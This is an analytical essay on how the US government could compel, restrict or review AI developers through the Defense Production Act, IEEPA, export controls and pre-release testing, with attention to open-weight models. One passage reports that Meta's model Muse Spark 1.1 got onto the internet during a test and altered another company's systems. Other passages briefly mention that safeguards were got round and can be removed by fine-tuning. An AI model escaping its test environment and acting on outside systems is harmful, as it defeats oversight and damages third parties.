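Whether Title I could have forced Anthropic to give way depends on what Hegseth wanted. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes two possible demands. The Pentagon might have wanted the same Claude without the contract terms that forbade mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, or it might have wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the model's own safeguards against those uses. He asks whether each demand is for a product the company already sells or for a new one, because the Act's authority over new products is much less clear.

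In a dispute over contract terms, the government could argue that it was asking for nothing new, because the model's weights and abilities would stay the same. Congress let the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks appropriate, and the terms of use are arguably such a condition. Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, go further and hold that the Act can make a company accept contracts for things it does not ordinarily make.

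Anthropic could reply that its limits are part of the service and that it sells Claude to nobody without them. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for an item it does not supply. Both grounds apply only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the government can override them. If it did, Anthropic could still argue that the statute does not authorise the override. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, thinks that Congress should have stated clearly that companies can be made to supply new products, and that it did not. The Supreme Court has also become sceptical of presidents who claim vast powers based on vague wording. Rozenshtein notes that it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs partly for this reason.

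Rozenshtein finds neither argument conclusive but thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government. He considers forced retraining harder to justify, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of services includes the "development" of critical technology. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) argue in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* that the safeguards developers train into a model shape its behaviour generally, so removing them produces a different system that may be unpredictable when lives are at stake. But they also report that Anthropic fine-tuned Claude Gov to have fewer restrictions than the civilian version, which the government could cite as evidence that Anthropic already made custom versions of Claude, including more permissive ones.

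A threat can work even if its legal basis is doubtful. Several of Anthropic's competitors had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before Hegseth set his deadline. But the threat had a weakness, because Hegseth was describing Anthropic as both a risk to the supply chain and a supplier so important that the government might have to compel it.

### What publication changes

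Rozenshtein's distinction matters much less for a model whose weights are public. The government can download and fine-tune such a model without the developer's help, so it never has to argue that the developer should build a new product. The developer therefore probably has no demand to refuse, and may never get the chance to challenge one in court, as the developer of a hosted model can.

The developer still has its licence, which may forbid military use. But if the government or an authorised contractor ignores that term, 28 U.S.C. 1498 lets the developer claim only money. The statute doesn't protect a contractor acting on its own initiative, so a court could order that contractor to stop.

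The compensation may also be small. The law provides for "reasonable and entire compensation", including the minimum damages in the Copyright Act, which are ordinarily $750 per work. A developer that gives its weights away would struggle to prove much larger losses, unless it also sold military or commercial licences. It would also have to discover the infringement, which could be hard if the military ran the model on a classified network.

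If copyright does not cover weights, the developer would have to argue that the government broke a contract by ignoring the licence. That claim would normally go to the Court of Federal Claims, which generally awards money, as it does for copyright claims. A licence that forbids military use therefore mainly exposes the US government to the risk of having to pay damages. It may still deter officials and contractors who prefer to avoid legal disputes, as Meta's experience with Llama suggests.

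Section 1498 limits what a copyright owner can win in court. It does not oblige anyone to hand over a private file, so the government still needs a power like the DPA to compel access to unpublished models.

### What is left to compel

Even a developer that publishes every finished model has other things a government may want.

| What the government wants | How it might get it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
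| Unreleased weights | A priority order | The developer may never have supplied them to anyone |
| A version without safeguards | An order for development work | It is probably a new product |
| Training data | A demand for reports and records | The Act allows this only for the government's own work under the Act |
| Engineers' labour | An order to their employer for a service it sells | The Act excludes contracts of employment, and staff can resign |
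| Computing capacity | A priority order or a set-aside | Hardly any, since providers sell it every day |

The rules on priority orders give unreleased weights some protection. A supplier may reject an order for an item it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. A laboratory that uses its best model only for internal research could rely on this exception, but not once it had delivered copies to a few customers. A supplier that has sold some of an item must accept priority orders up to the quantity it sold, and the government would need only one copy of the weights. A laboratory that had sold only hosted access could argue that access is a service and that it had never supplied the weights.

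Training data is harder to obtain as a product because few developers sell it. The government could use its information powers to find out what the data contains, but using them to collect data for training its own models would stretch their purpose. If a valid order required developers to hand over any data they license from publishers, the Act would protect them from the publishers' claims for damages.

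The Act excludes employment contracts, so the government cannot use a priority order to make an engineer work for it. It can order the company to perform a service, and the company will then assign its staff. But if the three people who know how to adapt a model resign, the order does not require them to return, and the company must tell the government that it cannot deliver on time.

Computing capacity fits the DPA better than anything else in the table. It is physical and often scarce, and a few large American companies sell it in standard units. A set-aside could make a cloud provider reserve thousands of processors for defence work. An open-weight laboratory that had booked them for its next training run would have to wait, and the provider would not owe it damages for the delay. The laboratory would receive no order, so it might find it hard to challenge the decision. A government could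 use a set-aside to punish a particular laboratory, although a court that saw evidence of that motive would probably disapprove.

### A priority order for a military version

Suppose an American laboratory has published model A under the Apache licence and sells hosted access to a stronger model, B, whose weights are private. The Pentagon sends the laboratory a DX-rated order to fine-tune a version of B for military planning and deliver it within 60 days. This version is to run on a classified network and not refuse questions about weapons.

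The laboratory should first check that the order is valid. A valid order must have a rating, a delivery date, an authorised signature and a statement that the supplier must follow the priority rules. If the order is valid, the laboratory has ten working days to accept it or reject it with written reasons.

The laboratory has little to hand over for model A, because the Pentagon can download it and its licence already permits military use. If the laboratory sells technical support for A, it must supply that to the Pentagon at the usual price, ahead of its other customers. The same applies to hosted access to B. The laboratory already sells this service, so it cannot refuse merely because it dislikes the customer or has promised the capacity to someone else. Its usual terms of use still apply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

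The laboratory can contest the rest of the order, though some of its objections are stronger than others. If it has fine-tuned B for banks or hospitals, it will struggle to claim that it does not offer fine-tuning, and the Pentagon will describe military planning as one more customer's speciality. It has a better case against removing the refusals if it has never done this for anyone. It also has a good case against delivering the weights if it has only ever sold access through its own servers. The Pentagon might reply that the laboratory already supplies weights to everyone because it published A, but A is a different model, and giving away one product does not amount to offering all the others.

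The result could be different if a contractor had placed the order instead. The rules let a supplier reject a rated order for a service that the buyer itself performs, unless the buyer is the US government. A contractor that fine-tunes models for the military might therefore be unable to compel the laboratory to do the same work. The contractor could still order access to B.

If the Commerce Department overrides these objections, the laboratory can no longer rely on the ordinary grounds for rejection, but it can still argue in court that the statute does not authorise the demand or that the Constitution forbids it. It cannot safely ignore the order, because of the criminal penalties. Rozenshtein expects a company in this position to comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days.

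A laboratory ordered to deliver its weights would need to reach a judge before the delivery date. If it won later, the judge could order the Pentagon to delete the weights, but the laboratory would have no way of checking a classified network. With hosted access, it could switch the access off after winning. Sixty days is probably enough time to reach a judge, but an emergency order that required an answer within hours might not leave enough.

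### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions. After declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the president can block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The government could use this power to stop an American laboratory from serving certain foreign customers, but would have little basis for using it to make the laboratory supply a model to the Pentagon, since that sale need not involve a foreign interest.

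The US government may be able to use IEEPA to restrict hosted models. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. But the essay concludes that IEEPA would have been an even weaker basis for the government's June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models than the export-control law the order relied on.

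The Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and broadened in 1994, bars the president from using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to regulate, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. Its examples include books, films, photographs, compact discs and news feeds. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok, because the app carried its users' videos across borders.

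Whether a model counts as informational material is unsettled. Legion Legaltech argued in a lawsuit against the June order that it does. The argument is strongest for published weights, which are a digital file that anyone can read and copy, like the contents of a compact disc. The counterargument is that people run weights rather than read them for what they express, so the file looks more like a machine part than a book. But the amendment protects information in any medium, whether or not people read it for what it expresses.

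Hosted access has a weaker claim to the exemption, because the Treasury's sanctions rules limit it to materials that already exist at the time of the transaction, and a hosted model generates each answer on request. A court that accepted this reading could allow sanctions on access to a hosted model but not on downloads of the same model's weights, which would make an open release safer from IEEPA than a commercial service. However, the exemption excludes some items controlled under export law, so the protection depends partly on whether those controls cover published weights.

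### Nationalisation

A government that cannot get what it wants by giving a company orders might try to seize the company. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to do so. The original DPA did include a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953.

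The Selective Service Act still contains one seizure power. The president can place compulsory orders for articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. If a company refuses to fill such an order, the government can take possession of its plant and run it. Congress was thinking of factories and mines. The government could argue that a data centre is also a plant, but the power covers only articles exclusively for military use, and a general-purpose model does not easily fit that description.

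Congress could pass a new law to nationalise a laboratory, but the government would have to pay the owners. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the state takes private property, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that such property can include trade secrets. Private weights would probably qualify. Compensation for a leading laboratory could run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

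Buying part of a company is easier. The government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and the Pentagon has bought stakes in other suppliers. *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) reported that a Senate panel wanted limits on such investments and a board to oversee them. A minority stake doesn't let the government dictate a release policy, but a company will think hard before publishing something the government wants kept private when the government is also its regulator, its customer and a large shareholder.

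Full ownership would let the state use the next model while keeping it secret, which the DPA does poorly. The state would obtain the laboratory's unreleased weights, data and machines, and as the owner it could decide not to publish the weights. It would not gain control of the models already released, and it could not stop the staff from resigning and starting a new company with the weights they had already published.

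## Export controls and the exclusion for published material

Export controls are better suited than the Defense Production Act to restricting models, and in June 2026 the US government used them to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos offline. But the rules do not apply to software and technology that anyone can freely obtain, so a developer can take its weights outside most export controls by publishing them, at least if it does so before the government intervenes.

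### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology. The EAR apply to items that are in the United States or originated there, and to some foreign products made with American parts or technology. Most items can go to most countries without a licence. BIS requires one for many items on its control list, depending on the destination, and for other items if the recipient or intended use is dangerous enough. The Entity List, for instance, names foreign parties to whom exports need a licence.

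An export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States, so emailing a file to a colleague in Toronto counts. Under the definition that the Harvard Law Review quotes, a deemed export is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, and it counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A San Francisco laboratory that gives technology to an Indian engineer on a work visa is therefore exporting it to India. If the engineer has a green card, there is no export, because US permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

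BIS usually imposes licence requirements by publishing a rule. It can also use an is-informed letter to notify one company privately that it now needs a licence for a specified export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule. Nvidia received some as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

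### The order against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and Anthropic offered it to fewer customers. A US company then reportedly told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. The method gave access to the model's ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

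On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

A second letter, on 26 June, exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Anthropic said it could now supply Mythos to a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable remained unavailable until 30 June, when the government withdrew the controls after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the 18-day shutdown helped Chinese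 developers of open-weight models. Lawfare reported that one of them, Z.ai, had released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as a model without borders.

Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, argues that the government reversed course because comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. That may have contributed, but the government also got a concession from Anthropic first.

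Commerce cited two legal bases for the order. One, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), authorises interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The second basis fits the order badly because the order also covered people with no link to military intelligence, such as a Canadian accountant. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual grounds for concern, but they knew of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on that basis.

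### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

Commerce also had to treat the use of a hosted model as an export, although the user receives only answers, not the weights or code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. A deemed export also requires a "release". When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that a release must reveal the technology and that potential access is not enough. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests BIS does not already have it.

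The government would probably reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means sending it a huge number of prompts and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can work back from a program's object code, the form that a computer runs, to something like its source code, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The comparison isn't perfect, because distillation may well be easier than reverse engineering. Even so, the government's argument would at most justify limits on bulk use, since a customer who asks three questions about tax law isn't distilling the model.

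Rozenshtein has also suggested that a single answer could be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. This theory avoids the problem of release because the user does receive the answer. But Lutnick's letter imposed the licence requirement on the two models and did not identify any such answers.

The objection is stronger than the reply, and BIS's later conduct supports it. To limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres, BIS in November 2026 required a licence to supply the chips to those data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It did not need to call the remote use itself an export.

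The government might still have won in court. Cremean (2026) argues that courts tend to uphold agencies' export decisions. Congress has also exempted these decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that the government exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution.

No judge ruled on the question, so Commerce can use the same theory against another hosted model. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to set the order aside. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that the company said Fable was integral to its platform and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's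 *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the firm that represented Legion.

### Weights and the published exclusion

Sending weights abroad fits the definition of an export much better than providing hosted access does. A developer that sends weights to Toronto has sent the model itself, and the Harvard Law Review essay accepts that giving a foreign employee access to weights is probably a release. Weights may not be "technology", which the EAR define as information required to develop, produce or use another item, but in that case they are probably software, which the EAR also cover.

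Unclassified technology or software is not subject to the EAR once it has become available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the current text of the published exclusion.

The requirement that material be unclassified rarely matters for a commercial model, because the government can normally classify only information that it owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. A version that a laboratory built under a secret Pentagon contract might not qualify for the exclusion. The exclusion covers both technology and software, so whether weights count as one or the other makes no difference here.

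Paragraph (a) then gives five examples of publication:

- subscriptions open to anyone who wants them
- libraries and other public collections
- unlimited distribution at conferences and similar events open to the interested public
- unlimited distribution in any form, including posting on public websites
- submitting work to certain people with the intention of making it public if it is accepted

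Uploading weights to an open page on Hugging Face fits the fourth example almost exactly. The fifth covers sending material to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers, conference organisers and researchers doing fundamental research. A laboratory might rely on it to send weights to an academic abroad before a release, but probably not to a foreign cloud company preparing for launch day.

Paragraphs (b) and (c) keep some encryption software and some files for making guns under the EAR even after publication. Neither mentions AI models.

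Oddly, the exclusion means that a laboratory may need a licence to send its weights privately to one trusted colleague abroad, but needs none for weights it has already posted publicly, which anyone can download, including foreign intelligence services. The rule makes more sense for textbooks, since a licence requirement would achieve little once anyone can buy a copy.

The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have used the exclusion to defend Fable. The exclusion's subscription example offers some support, because anyone could subscribe to Fable. But subscribers never received the model itself and could not pass it on, so the defence looks weak for a hosted model.

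### Licences that restrict users

Many developers publish weights under licences that forbid certain uses. The exclusion does not define "restrictions upon its further dissemination", so it is unclear whether those licence terms count. An earlier version, preserved in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 734.7 Published information and software*, required information to be "generally accessible to the interested public". For printed and electronic media, it also capped the price at the cost of reproduction and distribution. Since BIS rewrote the section in 2016, price has mattered less than whether recipients may pass the material on.

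The Apache and MIT licences clearly meet this test, since they let anyone redistribute the files. A licence that forbids weapons work but allows copying probably meets it too, because the test concerns dissemination, not use. The government could object that such licences often require each new recipient to accept the same terms. But many ordinary open-source licences also require this, and companies routinely treat software released under them as published.

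Weights released under a licence that forbids redistribution or excludes people in certain countries would probably not count as published. The same might be true of weights that people can download only after the developer approves their application. Meta released its first LLaMA model this way to selected researchers in 2023, and somebody soon leaked the weights. It is unclear whether a leak counts as publication, because the exclusion does not specify who must make the material available.

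A developer that vets downloaders as a safety measure may therefore leave its model subject to the EAR, while a similar model released to everyone is not.

### The 2025 control on closed weights

The US government wrote a control on model weights before the dispute with Anthropic. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mainly concerned chips, but it also created a new entry on the control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of advanced closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Companies could not export these weights to China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries. In other foreign countries, only companies headquartered in a group of favoured countries could store the weights, and only in data centres that met strict security standards, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

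The rule exempted open weights, regardless of the model's size. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that BIS judged that the benefits of publishing them "currently outweigh the risks". The word "currently" left room for BIS to revise that judgment. A company could also avoid the weight controls entirely by publishing its model's weights.

In May 2025, the Trump administration announced a plan to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. The head of BIS told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Many accounts date the repeal to that month, but the formal repeal, including the removal of ECCN 4E091, took effect on 19 November 2026 as part of the rule on remote access to chips.

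The control was therefore still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Chris McGuire pointed out on ChinaTalk that the administration had introduced a new control on models while declining to enforce the one it already had. The old control covered transfers of weights, so it would not have applied to the access Anthropic was selling. Now that ECCN 4E091 is gone, the control list has no entry written for model weights, and an is-informed letter is the quickest way for BIS to require a licence for them.

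### A letter on Thursday or on Saturday

Suppose an American laboratory plans to publish a model's weights, and BIS sends it an is-informed letter requiring a licence to export the model or release it to any foreign person.

If the letter comes on Thursday, the weights are still private and subject to the EAR. The laboratory has to stop sending copies to partners abroad. It also has to keep its foreign employees away from the weights, which might delay the launch even if publication were lawful.

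The law is unsettled on whether the laboratory may still publish on Friday. The laboratory could cite an older official set of questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (*15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*), in which a researcher who plans to publish results does not need a licence. The rules also do not cover sending the paper to a foreign journal's editors. If every first publication needed a licence, the exclusion would be of little use to anyone working on controlled technology.

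The government would reply that the exclusion applies only to material that "has been made available", and on Thursday nobody has yet made the weights available. Uploading them would send them to foreign users, and so would export an item that still needed a licence. The questions and answers also dealt with ordinary research, not with an item that BIS had named in a letter. The government's reading of the wording is plausible, although the laboratory's reading better fits the exclusion's purpose.

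A careful laboratory would seek a court ruling before publishing, because a wilful violation of export controls carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The government could then get much of what it wanted through delay alone. Interest in new open models fades quickly, so a laboratory that won its case in the autumn might have little reason to publish a model from June.

If the letter comes on Saturday, the weights have already been published and are no longer subject to the EAR. The government can send letters under 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b) only about items subject to the EAR, so the letter would not require the laboratory to take the page down. The government might argue that its statutory power to impose interim controls overrides an exclusion found only in regulations. But a private letter to one company would be a strange way to amend a public rule, and other people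 would already have copies by Saturday.

| What the laboratory wants to do | Letter on Thursday | Letter on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | Unsettled | Already done, and the page can stay up |
| Let foreign staff work with the weights | Needs a licence | Free to do so with the published version |
| Send the weights to a partner abroad | Needs a licence | The partner can download them |
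| Sell hosted access to foreigners | Needs a licence if Commerce's theory in June was right | Probably free to do so |
| Share an unpublished, stronger version abroad | Needs a licence if the letter covers it | Needs a licence if the letter covers it |

This gives both sides a reason to hurry. A laboratory that expects a letter from BIS can publish early, which is lawful as long as no licence requirement applies yet. To prevent publication, the government has to learn about a worrying model before its release and write to everyone who holds the weights. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so an American partner with its own copy might still be free to publish unless BIS had also written to it.

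### Whether BIS could narrow the exclusion

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could remove much of this protection by changing the published exclusion, which is in its own regulations, not the Export Control Reform Act. It would not have to consult the public first. BIS relied on 50 U.S.C. 4821(a) to make changes without prior notice and comment in an unrelated rule, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

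BIS could also publish a new control-list entry for models above some technical threshold, as Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest. This would help BIS restrict private transfers. It would not affect published weights unless BIS also amended the exclusion, because the control list applies only to items subject to the EAR.

BIS has amended the exclusion for particular products before. In 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed posted files for a 3D-printed pistol, and people downloaded them more than 100,000 times before the State Department had them removed. The State Department treated such files as military technology for several more years. In January 2020 the government moved most ordinary firearms to the Commerce Department's rules, where the exclusion for published material would have let anyone post the files, so BIS added paragraph (c) to the exclusion.

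Several states sued to keep the files under the State Department's control. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2021, holding that Congress had barred ordinary judicial review of both departments' decisions. A developer that challenged a new exception for model weights might face the same obstacle, although it could still bring a constitutional claim.

The gun exception covers only files that are posted online and ready to load into a machine that makes a firearm, frame or receiver. A written description of the same weapon can remain published. Weights resemble the gun files in that both are useful mainly when a machine loads them. But a gun file is used to make one kind of object, while a language model can help with tasks as different as homework and hacking. An exception for weights would need a threshold based on training compute or on tests of dangerous abilities, and BIS would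 have to keep revising it as models improved.

Paragraph (b), on encryption, offers a milder precedent. Published encryption source code is not subject to the EAR if it meets certain conditions. For years the main condition was that publishers email the government the code's location, but since 2021 BIS has required this only for non-standard cryptography. A similar rule for models would give officials a record of releases without requiring developers to get permission, but it would not stop a dangerous release.

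A full licence requirement would be hard to combine with an open release, because the developer would have to check who was downloading the model and nobody could freely pass it on. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would be porous and would disrupt American innovation and influence. They would also barely affect the most popular open models, since Chinese companies make them.

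The exclusion has so far had political support. In August 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). But such a position can change quickly. The same administration had criticised Biden's controls as a burden on innovation before it issued the June order. If BIS narrowed the exclusion, groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which fought the encryption controls in the 1990s, would probably challenge the change on free-speech grounds.

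### Where export controls can still work

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer now at the Law Reform Institute, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), he argues that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". In an earlier article for Just Security, he treated weights and outputs as separate problems, because a foreign adversary can benefit from a model's outputs without obtaining its weights. Controls on outputs can do little once the weights are public.

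Under the current rules, the government's power to restrict a model is clearest before the developer publishes the weights. Private weights are subject to the EAR, and a licence requirement can stop a company from sending them abroad. The same is true of anything a developer keeps back when it releases a model, such as its training code or a stronger version.

The exclusion also does not always protect technical help. BIS can restrict Americans' support for foreign military-intelligence services even when the product is outside the EAR. A developer would take a legal risk by helping such a service adapt a model it has published, although the service could download the model and adapt it without help.

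BIS has concentrated on chips, the remaining chokepoint. Its November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined speed, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule could slow the training of the next large Chinese model, but it would do much less to stop anyone from using a model that is already public. Even the largest open release of 2026 would fit on about two dozen H100s if quantized to four bits per weight.

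## Government review and licensing before release

A government that wants to stop an open release has to act while the weights are still private, so it needs to know in advance what the model can do. It can find out through pre-release review, in which officials or outside experts test the model. Licensing goes further by requiring the government's approval before release. By December 2026 the United States had a review system that was officially voluntary and reportedly left out open-weight models, and Congress was considering three stricter bills.

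### From monitoring to testing

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, advised the US government to monitor open weights but not restrict them. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had called for the study. The NTIA assessed marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with other models and tools. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting the models of the day or to rule out restricting later ones. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for warning signs and keep the ability to act. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged American companies to publish open models.

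By the summer of 2026 the administration was worried about models that can find and exploit software flaws. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers may ask whether a model in progress qualifies. They may also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may help choose those partners. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026).

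The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so a developer that follows the whole procedure may wait much longer than a month to release it to the public. Staged access suits a hosted model, because its provider can admit a few banks and hospitals first and widen access later. The developer of an open-weight model could also share it privately with a few defenders first, but publishing the weights then gives everyone access at once.

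The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for publishing or releasing models. This gives developers little protection, because another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, and a third prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration used one of those existing powers, export control, to force Fable and Mythos offline.

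### Pressure behind the voluntary system

The law firm WilmerHale noted in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the order relies on incentives to take part rather than legal enforcement. But companies have found the government's requests hard to refuse. OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 available to everyone at launch, but it began with a limited preview, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was "at the request of the US government". It also told the government who was taking part. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad launch.

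The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, goes too far in arguing that this formalised government approval of releases, since no rule obliged OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic and could not tell whether refusing would bring a similar letter. For this reason, Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls the system "voluntary in name only" in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026).

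The framework that the June order called for was nearly ready by early August, when White House officials went through it with large technology companies. Three people familiar with the policy told POLITICO that it would focus on the best American models, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). The White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*.

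The document was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article about what Conner calls a "de facto" licensing system, noted that outsiders did not know which models the document covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests American models.

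The NSA's tests are also secret, so a developer cannot work out for itself whether its next model will cross the threshold. The government shares its assessments only "as appropriate". Most start-ups and universities, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, have no staff with security clearances and would have trouble contesting a classified result.

The system has continued to expand, with another order and an industry accord in September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the SI Force, a White House body, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

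An open-weight developer should not put much trust in the exemption. It is part of an unpublished framework that the White House can change without telling anyone, and it does not stop the Commerce Department from sending an is-informed letter before a release.

### The dispute over the exemption

Hess described the exemption as covering open-weight models from American companies, while MacCarthy took it to cover Chinese ones as well. The difference matters little while review is voluntary, because the US government cannot make Alibaba or DeepSeek take part.

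The exemption followed a lobbying campaign by Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association. Some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, and Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on open weights. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days after its release, following news coverage of their absence. Anthropic had not signed by late July, according to Masnick (2026), a Techdirt writer who is critical of the company's position. MacCarthy agrees with the campaign that a ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but he does not think this justifies exempting them from testing.

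The main argument for including open-weight models in the review is that published weights can't be recalled, so the test before release is the last chance to prevent harm. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. The exemption would leave that version out of the review, so a release that is harder to reverse would get less scrutiny.

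Opponents reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, or copy its abilities through distillation. This answer is weak because the provider of a hosted model can inspect and refuse fine-tuning jobs, and distillation creates a second model without changing the first.

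Reviewers can test the model in the form an attacker would use. OpenAI did this before it published GPT-OSS in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. Government testers could do the same, although this would take far more computing power than asking the finished model questions.

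Cost is a stronger argument for the exemption. A large company can delay a finished model for a month and assign a team to work with the testers, but a start-up with one model and little revenue may not be able to. Some large developers of closed models also support compulsory testing. On the day Trump signed the June order, OpenAI called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to run mandatory tests of the most powerful models, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. OpenAI could afford these tests more easily than its smaller competitors.

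The tests are also immature. In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology objected that OpenAI's plan depends on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. If nobody knows in advance what a model must do to pass, the uncertainty will hurt small developers most, because they have less money for repeated attempts.

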